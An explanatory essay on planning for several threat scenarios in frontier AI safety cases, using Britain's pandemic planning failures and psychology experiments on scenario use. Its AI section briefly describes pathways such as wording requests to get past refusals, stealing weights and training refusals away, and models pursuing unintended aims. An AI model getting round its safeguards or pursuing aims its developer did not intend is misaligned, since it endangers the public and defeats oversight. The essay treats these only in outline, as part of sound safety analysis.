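# Planning for several threat scenarios in frontier AI safety cases and release decisions

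## Safety cases, threat models and scenarios

A safety case is a written argument, together with the evidence for it, that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Operators of British nuclear plants have written safety cases for decades, and the chemical, offshore oil and railway industries later adopted them. Since 2024, researchers and developers have been trying to adapt them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

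A frontier AI model can lead to severe harm if someone uses it to make a weapon or break into a computer network, or if it acts against its developer's intentions. A developer who wants to release the model has to deal with all of these risks without knowing how people will use it or how much they will improve it afterwards. People loosely call this "planning for several scenarios", a phrase that covers three different tasks.

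### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the example of a claim that reactor fuel will keep its radioactive products sealed in, both in normal operation and in the faults that engineers anticipate. The evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as calculations, test results and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. An engineer might argue that the fuel's metal casing stays whole below a certain temperature and that no anticipated fault heats it past that point. Furnace tests would support the first point, and a calculation for each fault would support the second. The author also has to state which plant and period the claim covers and which assumptions it relies on. An operator who loads a different fuel has to make a new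 argument.

A safety case needs an argument connecting its evidence to its claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that one AI safety case skipped this argument and attached its evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyber attack. A low test score supports that claim only if someone explains why the test would have revealed the ability to carry out such attacks if the model had it.

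Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketched all the parts of a safety case for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters. Anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The claim is that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. They argue that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous abilities, which they list. The evidence includes capability tests, a report from outside testers who attacked the system, and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise the model's abilities. They offered the sketch as an illustration and did not claim that such a case would be good enough. It is hard to see how capability tests alone could establish a probability that small.

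### From reactors to AI models

In 1957 a state plutonium-production reactor at Windscale caught fire. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces the country's first nuclear licensing law and its nuclear inspectorate to that fire. UK Parliament's *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the early legislation. It required companies to hold a site licence to install or run a reactor and allowed the minister to attach safety conditions. One licence condition now obliges the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, though the Act's licensing sections do not contain the phrase "safety case". Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965.

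Other industries took up the idea later. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a history by an official in Australia's offshore safety administration, begins with Lord Robens's review of health and safety at work, which reported in 1972. One of the review's principles was that those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it. Disasters drove much of the later regulation. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974. The 1976 chemical disaster at Seveso, Italy, led to a European directive, under which Britain began requiring written safety reports from manufacturers in 1984. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases only after 167 men died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. In all these industries, the operator writes the case and an independent regulator challenges it, with the power to prohibit the activity.

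Wilkinson thought that most of the benefit of a safety case came from writing it. While preparing its safety case, one offshore operator noticed long stretches of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this. This is only anecdotal evidence, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe that they do.

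AI researchers began working seriously on safety cases in 2024. Besides the paper by Buhl and colleagues, that year produced one by Joshua Clymer and others, which Feakins and colleagues describe as a foundation for later work. The British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, started a research programme on safety cases. It noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included something similar in their plans for more capable models. AISI said that developers could argue that the models of the time lacked the ability to cause certain severe harms, but that nobody yet knew how to write a full safety case for much more advanced ones.

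Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, object instead that developers tend to start AI safety cases once the model exists and to argue from its behaviour in tests. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but they rely on the design decisions they made during development as well. The objection is strong when there are several routes to harm, because a developer can take some precautions only during training, such as leaving texts about weapons out of the training data.

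### Risks, pathways and triggers

Many AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks they test for and what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks as they stood in December 2025.

Four groups of risk matter most here. In biological and chemical misuse, a person uses a model's help to make a weapon that they could not have made alone. In a cyber attack, a person uses a model to automate or strengthen an attack on computer systems, including those that run essential services. Misalignment means a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer or user did not intend. Automated AI research means models do the work of expert researchers and so speed up AI development, perhaps to a pace at which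 people cannot keep up with checking the results.

The companies did not agree on this list. Google DeepMind's framework covered all four groups and added harmful manipulation, while Meta's covered only cyber attack and chemical and biological risks. The choice matters because a developer is unlikely to write an argument about a risk it has not listed.

A *threat model* describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and with what result. An example from Meta's framework is a small group of people with low or moderate skill who obtain a known biological or chemical weapon with a model's help. (Safety engineers would speak of a hazardous event, which Feakins and colleagues regard as a rough equivalent.)

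A *pathway* is one sequence of steps to the harm, and a threat model may contain several. Someone in that small group might open an ordinary account, word requests to get past the model's refusals, and use the answers to solve a problem in the laboratory. The group might instead steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, then train the refusals away and run the copy where the developer can't see it. Both pathways end in the same weapon but need different precautions, because monitoring accounts helps only against the first and securing the servers helps only against the second.

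A *scenario* is a description of a situation used to test a plan, without claiming that the situation will happen. For example, a scenario might suppose that a year after release, outside programmers have built tools around the model that let it do far more than it could on the first day. Usage of the term is inconsistent, and Meta uses "threat scenarios" for numbered entries that are closer to pathways.

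A *contingency plan* is a course of action chosen in advance in case a stated assumption fails. Under Meta's framework, for example, the company will stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk.

A *trigger* is an observable event or measured value, fixed in advance, that starts a review or a change of plan. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of better prompting and tools and a stated amount of further training. Once the model exceeds that allowance, the developer must write a new safety case.

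### Three meanings of "several scenarios"

Harm can come through several pathways at once. On the day of a public release, one person may be trying to get around the model's refusals while another tries to steal the weights and the model itself misbehaves on a long task. A safety case must show that the remaining risk from each pathway is acceptably low (nobody can show that it is zero). An excellent argument about weapons does not make up for a missing one about theft. In the nuclear guide, ONR likewise expects operators to identify all the significant faults and hazards.

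The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in September 2006 shows that a safety case can address most risks and still miss a fatal one. Leaking fuel met a hot pipe, the aircraft caught fire in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the manufacturers' safety case left 40% of the risks without proper closure or mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The manufacturers also had not dealt with the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where fuel and heat came together.

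Haddon-Cave blamed a habit of arguing that equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and he wanted safety cases renamed "risk cases". The Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, according to Feakins and colleagues, but the habit he described is a danger under either name. A single fault may also open several pathways at once. For example, if a user finds wording that defeats a model's refusals in general, both the biological and the cyber pathway may open. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is one reason why combining claims about separate hazards takes care.

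Some scenarios are mutually exclusive. For example, outside tools may add very little to a model in the year after its release, or they may add a great deal. The planner then looks for a plan that would be tolerable in every scenario, and usually has to include some protection that turns out to be unnecessary. AISI reasoned this way about its own research. The performance of AI models might level off before severe risks became possible, in which case much of the work on safety cases for advanced models would have been unnecessary. AISI treated this uncertainty as a reason to prepare for both possibilities.

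A developer can also prepare several plans and apply one at a time. OpenAI's framework, in the version that METR compared, has two capability thresholds for the risks it tracks, High and Critical. When a model reaches High, OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards against the harm before release. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI requires those safeguards during development too, even if no one plans to release the model. This lets the company avoid the strictest requirements until a model's capabilities make them necessary. But the approach depends heavily on tests detecting that a model has crossed a threshold, and on the stricter safeguards being ready by then.

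Pathways and futures are easy to confuse. A planner who treats pathways as rival futures will prepare for the most likely one and leave the others open. The reverse error is to treat every imaginable future as already here and demand full protection against all of them, which may keep the developer from ever releasing anything. A contingency plan also does not close a pathway when the harm is irreversible, as with stolen weights, because a company cannot recall a copied file however well it has rehearsed its response.

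A single release decision can easily involve all three tasks. The developer blocks the pathways to harm that the current model creates, leaves a safety margin for how the model may change, and keeps a more limited release available as a fallback.

### Release options and who chooses among them

From the widest access to the narrowest, a developer's main options are these:

- publish the weights, so that anyone can download, alter and run the model
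- release it generally through an app or a programming interface, and keep the weights on the developer's servers
- restrict access to chosen customers or testers
- keep the model for internal use by the developer's own staff
- make no use of it at all, which may include stopping its training

A developer can also delay release or widen access in stages. It can usually narrow access later, unless it has published the weights. Narrower access helps most against misuse by outsiders. It helps much less with misalignment, automated AI research or theft, since a model that only employees use can still act against their intentions, speed up the building of its successor or be stolen. This is presumably why many frameworks cover development as well as release. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

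Buhl and colleagues describe a process that a typical developer could follow, in which a safety case team writes the argument, an internal review team evaluates it, and the company's leadership makes the decision. At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, so it strongly influences which pathways need an argument. Safety engineers use the term "risk owner" for the person or organisation that decides whether to accept the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the safeguards, or to spend more on reducing it. In a nuclear plant, the risk owner is the operator, but a regulator can reject its decision. In the internal process that Buhl and colleagues outline, the developer both writes the case and accepts the risk, and there is an outside check only if the developer invites one or the law requires it.

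## Britain's influenza plan and the Covid-19 pandemic

Before Covid-19, the British government had spent years preparing for an influenza pandemic, and many people thought it had prepared well. The Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries' readiness for epidemics, put Britain second in the world in 2019. But the pandemic that came in 2020 was caused by a coronavirus, and ministers almost entirely abandoned their plan. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. She chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can legally compel evidence. Her team obtained more than 200 witness statements for this first report, so this failure is better documented than most failures of single-scenario plans.

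### How officials built the scenario

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, drew up the risk assessments that guided national and local emergency planning. It grouped similar risks and described each group through one "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the emergency that was not intended as a prediction. Scenarios had to meet a threshold of likelihood, and in 2014 and 2016 officials left out anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. Each scenario's consequences also had to be representative of its group, so that one plan could serve for the whole group.

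The Department of Health designed two scenarios for human infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic. The other was a newly emerging disease that stayed small, which the department modelled on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus. Hallett sets out the estimates from three successive risk assessments, in which "casualties" are people harmed but not killed:

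| Risk assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 50% of the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million (50%) | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million (50%) | 200 | 2,000 |

For influenza, planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of the sick would die, which meant 820,000 deaths among 32.8 million cases. They put the chance of a pandemic at 3% in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. The figures for an emerging disease had a weaker basis. In 2013 the department's expert committee had called such an event likely, but said it could not suggest any further estimate of likelihood or impact.

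The two sets of figures also rest on different assumptions about the response. The influenza estimate left out countermeasures because their effect would depend on the virus. The 2019 estimate for an emerging disease assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Part of the gap between 820,000 deaths and 200 comes from this difference. Nobody wrote a scenario for a new disease that spread too widely for small-scale tracing.

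### From the scenario to the plan

The government's only UK-wide pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Officials thought they could adapt it to other respiratory diseases ("ready for flu, ready for anything"). They assumed that a new virus would almost certainly spread whatever they did, so they planned to cope with the deaths. They expected 210,000 to 315,000 in the first 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. The government would advise people on hygiene and limiting contact, and encourage healthy people to carry on as normal. The strategy contained nothing on suppression, which means cutting transmission enough to shrink the epidemic.

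Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that this fatalism was a bigger error than choosing the wrong virus. He had an interest in blaming a plan he had inherited, and Hallett points out that he had been responsible for it since July 2018. But he is probably right, because a plan for severe influenza that included ways of slowing transmission would have given ministers much of what they needed against a coronavirus.

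Health agencies based their preparations for emerging diseases on the small scenario. England had four new treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with two beds each. Public Health England, the agency that developed tests and traced contacts, planned for a few hundred cases, which it called "large scale". Its chief executive, Duncan Selbie, told the Inquiry that mass testing and mass contact tracing were never part of its plan. Britain therefore had tracing and isolation for hundreds of patients, but its plan for millions included neither.

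The same bias affected the stockpiles. The government had built up vaccines and protective equipment, few of which it needed in the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009–10, but it had no comparable reserve of testing capacity. In a later report, which LBC covered in *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*, the Inquiry found that scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020. But the government abandoned community testing and tracing that March because it lacked tests, equipment and the capacity to process samples. The Inquiry thought this made lockdowns more likely.

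No one had worked out the effects of the response itself, either. A lockdown closes businesses, the government borrows to support people who cannot work, and the debt may leave less money for health care later. The Treasury had no economic strategy for a pandemic. George Osborne, a former chancellor, told the Inquiry that he knew of no Western finance ministry that had planned for an entire population staying at home for months. In April 2022 a government board noted that national output had fallen by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown, and that the risk assessments still did not fully cover the effects of such measures. Ministers also had no guidelines on when to impose a lockdown, so they had to improvise criteria during the emergency.

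The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland could have taken a different approach, but they copied the risk assessment method and adopted the 2011 strategy. This was a common-cause failure, in which the same mistakes weakened preparations in all four nations.

### What the exercises had shown

Several of the missing measures had come up in exercises years earlier. In June 2003, after Britain confirmed its first case of SARS, officials held Exercise Shipshape and noted the importance of contact tracing, quarantine, border health checks and protective equipment. Two years later, the Health Protection Agency recorded that other countries had controlled SARS through tracing, quarantine and isolation at home, without a rapid test, vaccine or effective treatment.

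Exercise Alice, in February 2016, dealt with MERS, another coronavirus disease, which had caused an outbreak in South Korea the year before. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked about the South Korean response, which had included quarantining about 17,000 people. The exercise produced 12 actions, including developing a test that laboratories could scale up, writing a briefing paper on South Korea, and comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone. Its most senior official, Christopher Wormald, told the Inquiry that the department had partly pursued some of them, but it did not complete the paper on South Korea or the planning for quarantine.

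Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger, with more than 950 people taking part over three days. It began in the seventh week of an imagined influenza pandemic, so participants could not practise stopping the virus early. They still found that British plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. Hallett reports that many of those who would have had to carry out the plans never heard about this finding. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies in each area, took part in Cygnus. The association that represents local councils did not learn about Alice until 2022.

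In February 2017 a ministerial committee agreed that planners should describe pandemics with various characteristics, and that officials should consider more radical ways of controlling transmission. The first point was close to a request for several scenarios, three years before Covid-19. Officials set up a board to follow up Cygnus but left both points out of its work plan. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when the government was moving staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. By June 2020 the government had still not finished acting on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus.

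### What the Inquiry recommended

Hallett identified five flaws in the risk assessments:

- Officials relied too heavily on one scenario and on its likelihood.
- They planned for the effects of a disease instead of trying to prevent its spread.
- They paid too little attention to the way one emergency, or the response to it, can set off others.
- They neglected long-term risks and the people most exposed to them, such as those in poor health or poverty.
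- They did not connect the assessment to what the country could actually do, for instance how many people it could test.

She wants assessors to identify a risk, build the capabilities to meet it, and then recalculate the risk given the capabilities that exist, because a country that can test and trace on a large scale faces a smaller risk from the same virus.

Hallett recommends that governments move away from relying on single reasonable worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios that represent both the different risks and the variation within each one. This is the third of ten Module 1 recommendations in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*. For pandemics, she suggests planning for diseases that kill from 0.01% to 10% or more of patients. Officials would compare the benefits and side effects of possible responses in advance. She also wants a UK-wide exercise at least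 every three years and "red teams" from outside government to challenge official assumptions.

She agrees with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the risk assessments in 2021, that likelihood should carry less weight, because it is often hard to estimate and unlikely events can do enormous harm. This seems right for pandemics, but likelihood is a convenient way to keep the list short, and planners who rely on it less need some other reason for leaving things out.

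### What the government has done since

The government added more general pandemic and emerging-disease scenarios to its 2022 risk assessment. Hallett welcomed the change but thought it unfinished. The government promised a new pandemic strategy in its response to her report, and in March 2026 it published the *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaces the 2011 influenza strategy. In the part that applies to England, the UK Government (2026) commits to adapting to any future pandemic threat, not just preparing for another Covid-19. The UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* announces the funding for the plans, which include large-scale testing and tracing, stockpiles of protective equipment and an All Pandemic Hazards Bill.

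The government has held another exercise, Pegasus. A ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2026) describes it as the largest non-military exercise ever held in the UK and a test of the response to a prolonged crisis. Ministers used its early findings in the March strategy but scheduled the full report for winter 2026. The Inquiry had asked for publication within three months of an exercise ending.

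Progress on the other recommendations is mixed. In June 2025 the UK Government (2025) declared the recommendation on regular reports to legislatures closed, but it was still giving updates on those about holding exercises and publishing their lessons. It says it has made significant changes to its crisis structures, and the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard of progress. In Scotland, a ministerial group on pandemics was supposed to meet every six months, but the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) records that the group received a written update in early 2026 instead of meeting, and that its next meeting had no date. Missed meetings were also an early sign of trouble after Cygnus.

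The Faculty of Public Health's *FPH Policy Response to the DHSC Pandemic Preparedness Strategy (2026)* (2026) welcomes the strategy but asks for improvements, starting with how leaders make decisions under uncertainty. In a survey covered in IBTimes UK's *Why the UK is Now Less Equipped for a Pandemic Than Before*, 69% of National Health Service staff had no confidence in the country's ability to deal with another pandemic, though this result tells us more about staff morale than about laboratories or stockpiles.

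### How far the lesson holds

Some of the influenza work was useful. By January 2020 officials had finished a draft pandemic bill and some of the planning for large numbers of deaths. During Cygnus, Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, refused to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, which led officials to write new protocols for such decisions. Wormald told the Inquiry that protective equipment never ran out nationally, although there were local shortages and some people had to use the wrong kind.

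Even Operation Yellowhammer, which had taken staff away from pandemic planning, had benefits. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, learned more about supply chains and increased its stocks of critical medicines. Much of this evidence comes from ministers and officials with a record to defend. Still, spare staff and medicines plausibly help in almost any emergency, including ones nobody had planned for.

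Experts throughout the Western world regarded influenza as the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett accepts that it was rational to include the two scenarios that officials chose. She criticises the officials for leaving out a new disease at pandemic scale. Her criticism does not rest on hindsight alone, because the World Health Organization listed SARS and MERS as research priorities in 2017 and 2018. In 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown disease that might cause the next pandemic.

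The method had also drawn warnings. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, wrote in 2010 that people might mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. The government's chief scientific adviser asked for more attention to prevention once in 2013 and twice in 2014. The criticism about lockdowns depends more on hindsight. Osborne said nobody had thought such a policy possible until China tried it in 2020.

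It is much less clear that a longer list would have changed what the government spent. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told the Inquiry that the Secretariat did not realistically have the capacity to use multiple pandemic scenarios. Officials also neglected scenarios already on the list. Between 2008 and 2019 the risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for this plan, the government did not produce one, and Hallett is not satisfied that it ever existed. The Department of Health put its study of quarantine in East Asia on hold to free up staff. Even for influenza, which was at the top of the list, the government did not finish acting on most of the lessons from Cygnus.

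However, the numbers in the scenarios did matter when agencies decided how large a system to build. An agency that expects 2,000 casualties has little reason to arrange testing for millions of people. A third scenario with pandemic-sized numbers would have made the shortage obvious and forced someone to decide whether to accept it. That person might well have decided not to pay to fix it, but listing the item would still have helped, because a minister can question an unfunded item on a list and omissions are hard to notice (psychologists have tested this experimentally).

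Hammond's objection about capacity is strongest if every scenario needs its own detailed plan. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, told the Inquiry that it was impossible to have highly specific responses to every eventuality, but that some general capabilities were important across many of them. Planners could use several scenarios to identify the capabilities that recur, such as testing, tracing, isolation and spare hospital beds, and fund those first. This would cost far more than writing another scenario, but it would not require a separate system for each disease.

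### South Korea's preparations

South Korea had made investments of this kind after its MERS outbreak in 2015. It added hospital beds for isolation and rooms with ventilators and dialysis, and built up a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Public Health England, by contrast, had thought before the pandemic that it was unlikely to use private laboratories. When Covid-19 arrived in January 2020, South Korean health officials rapidly identified and isolated people who might be infectious. Wormald told the Inquiry that the key difference was how large an outbreak each country could contain.

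According to LBC, the later report on testing also describes Singapore, Australia and Germany as better prepared than Britain, and says they had markedly lower death rates in the first six months. Preparation cannot explain the whole difference, because countries also differed in other ways, including how strictly they controlled their borders.

The comparison supports spending on testing and isolation more than it supports planning for many scenarios. South Korea prepared for a coronavirus because it had just suffered from one. In that respect it also planned for a single scenario, and it was lucky that the next pandemic was similar, although its laboratories and isolation beds would have been useful against many other diseases.

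## Experiments on whether several scenarios improve decisions

Hallett's advice to plan with a wider range of scenarios assumes that people decide better after seeing several. Many planners share this assumption, and *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) recommends scenario analysis to AI developers. But psychologists have rarely tested this assumption on people making real decisions, and their results conflict. The evidence on how people misread lists and stories about risk is much stronger.

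### Shell before the 1973 oil crisis

The best-known success story comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Pierre Wack, who ran its scenario work from 1971 to 1981, described it in *Scenarios* (1985).

In the late 1960s Shell planned with a system that looked six years ahead and assumed that the oil business would go on growing much as before. Longer-range studies cast doubt on this, suggesting that importing countries would soon need so much Middle Eastern oil that the producers could charge far more for it. In 1971 Wack's team gave top managers four scenarios that varied factors such as economic growth and producing countries' taxes. The managers could not use them. Wack blamed the design, because the scenarios set out the uncertainties without helping anyone judge them.

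The team then studied how much oil each producing country had and how much money it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia, for example, could pump far more oil but would have struggled to spend the income, and inflation would have reduced the value of money it left in the bank. It therefore had little reason to produce as much as importers wanted.

In September 1972 Wack's team presented six scenarios in two groups. In one group, oil supplies broke down in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. In the other, the world found enough oil. The team wrote these optimistic scenarios mainly to show managers how implausible their expectations were. One of them needed three "miracles": large discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to sell as much as importers wanted, and no war or accident that required spare supplies. The real disruption came in October 1973, with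 the Arab oil embargo. Wack claims that by then managers across Shell shared a picture of what was happening, and that the company adjusted faster because it had given its national companies more freedom to decide.

This is weak evidence for planning with several scenarios. Wack was describing his own work, and he did not compare Shell's results with those of companies that planned differently. Companies whose scenarios missed the crisis had little reason to publish articles about them. Wack estimated that even within Shell, no more than a third of the critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios.

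His account also suggests that much of the benefit came from a good forecast. By 1973 the team regarded the disruption as certain and was unsure only about its date, its size and how people would react. It replaced the scenarios in which oil stayed plentiful with two "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. When the embargo began, Shell's planners were close to arguing for a single future, and they were right about it. Harvard Business Review (2013) argues that Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction. If so, the embargo is a poor test of them, and scenarios should be tested on whether they improve people's decisions.

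### What people overlook in an incomplete list

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and divides its possible causes into branches. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risk of accidents in complex systems such as nuclear reactors. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice missing branches in a fault tree for a more familiar failure, a car that will not start. Their later paper, *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), gives the main figures.

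One group of 93 people saw a tree with six branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh category, "all other problems". They had to divide 100 starting failures among the seven categories. Two smaller groups of students saw trees with three of the six branches removed. All participants read in the instructions that the categories probably did not cover all possibilities, so anyone who noticed the gaps could have assigned more failures to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics.

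| Who saw the shortened tree | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if they had allowed for the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (no starting system, ignition or mischief) | 29 | 14% | 47% |
| Students (no battery, fuel or engine) | 26 | 23% | 61% |
| Mechanics (no starting system, ignition or mischief) | 16 | 22% | 44% |

The participants shifted most of the missing share to the branches they could see. Students who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 26% of failures, while those whose tree lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief blamed it for 43%. In a second study, people who saw shortened trees also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely, so leaving out a cause can make the whole risk look smaller.

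The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. That is a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. But the experiment is too small to show how much expertise helps, since only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the shortened one.

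Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may be unable to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The remedy depends on the explanation. If people trust the list too much, an official-looking document may mislead them more than a rough one. If they cannot think of the missing causes, someone has to find them, and a warning that the list may be incomplete, like the one in the original instructions, will do little good.

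Engineers have made similar omissions with real systems. Slovic and colleagues cite the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that losing pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls, and a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which damaged all five emergency cooling systems because nobody had kept their electrical cables apart. A fault tree that treated those systems as independent would have had a branch for each one but none for a fire that damaged them all. An outside reviewer reading a developer's list of AI hazards faces the same difficulty as the students, and probably knows less about AI models than they knew about cars.

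### Scenarios and confidence

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched for experiments on whether scenario planning changes managers' judgement and found only three, all with students as subjects. They also found a field study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and made more profit, but successful companies may have more time and money for planning. In 2004, Paul Schoemaker, one of the method's most cited advocates, called the evidence for its usefulness anecdotal. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), who want to automate scenario planning, still describe the evidence that it counters bias as mixed.

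Two of the student experiments measured confidence. People are usually too sure of their estimates. According to Slovic and colleagues, when people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time, instead of 2%. Experts make the same mistake. Seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges contained it. A method that made people widen their ranges would therefore usually help.

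In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker asked MBA students to estimate quantities such as profit margin or market share for a business issue of their own choice. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. However, the experiment had no control group, so they may have become less certain simply because they had spent longer thinking about the question.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did use a control group, and their result conflicts with the earlier one. Psychology undergraduates made forecasts over five decades for quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population. Those who used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who used none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the control group may explain the disagreement, or that the MBA students knew more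 about their subject. The two experiments also measured different things, since a person can widen a range and still feel more confident in the figure in the middle.

Pairing a good scenario with a bad one may make forecasts worse. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people made forecasts from a best-case or a worst-case scenario, and some also saw the opposite scenario. Those who saw both were more confident in their forecasts, which were also more extreme in the direction of the scenario they were working from. A safety team that shows its managers a best case and a worst case may lead them to exaggerate both.

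In the remaining student experiment, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described in different words, such as lives saved instead of lives lost. Scenario planning reduced the bias, and the students who used it also thought their decisions were better. The reduction in bias is encouraging, but people's opinions of their own decisions are a poor guide to how good those decisions are.

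### A test on transport experts

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenario planning on transport experts, who have an obvious use for it because roads and ports take years to build and last for decades. They held three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, which wanted advice on what to invest in over the next 30 years. Freight company executives, government planners and other experts took part, and the agencies told them their views would inform the real plans.

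In the first two workshops, each expert filled in a questionnaire judging a list of possible investments a few days beforehand, before seeing any scenario. The researchers then assigned everyone to one of three or four scenarios, at random within each type of organisation. The experts spent the first part of the day discussing their scenario and voting on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. They then filled in the questionnaire again, heard how the same investments had fared in the other scenarios, and filled it in a third time.

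Overall, the experts were about as confident after seeing several scenarios as they were before. At an ocean port, average confidence was 81% both times, although 198 of 285 individual judgements changed. At a state transport department, 189 of 343 judgements changed and the overall pattern of confidence stayed much the same. These studies also had no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. People often answer the same question differently a few days later, so without a control group it is unclear how many of the changes came from the scenarios.

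The direction in which judgements moved after a single scenario is more informative. At the port, when experts changed their view of an investment their group had found useful, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% of all changes. When their group had found the investment wasteful, 69% of the changes were against it, compared with 53% of all changes. This is slightly circular, because the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful, but it suggests that they took the details of their scenario into account.

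At the port, experts changed 71% of their judgements after one scenario, but only 37% of those they had been completely certain about. Some of this difference may be an artefact, because someone who is already completely certain cannot become more certain. The result is still discouraging for a developer who hopes a scenario exercise will change a very confident executive's mind.

In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose one of four ways to invest in each of 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that type of infrastructure and decide on projects later. After seeing several scenarios, the experts chose specific projects 50% of the time, down from 65%, and their support for the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%.

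This shift towards flexibility is probably the most useful result for release decisions, since a developer that begins with restricted access can still widen it later. But the evidence for it is not very strong. The researchers stated in the questionnaire which options were more flexible, which may have hinted at the answer they wanted. The experts would not be accountable for their recommendations. The researchers also treated 351 answers from 27 people as if they were independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Nobody checked whether the flexible choices turned out better.

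### Vivid scenarios and unwelcome ones

A detailed story tends to feel more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole sequence has about a 33% chance. A reader who finds every step believable may still think the ending is probable.

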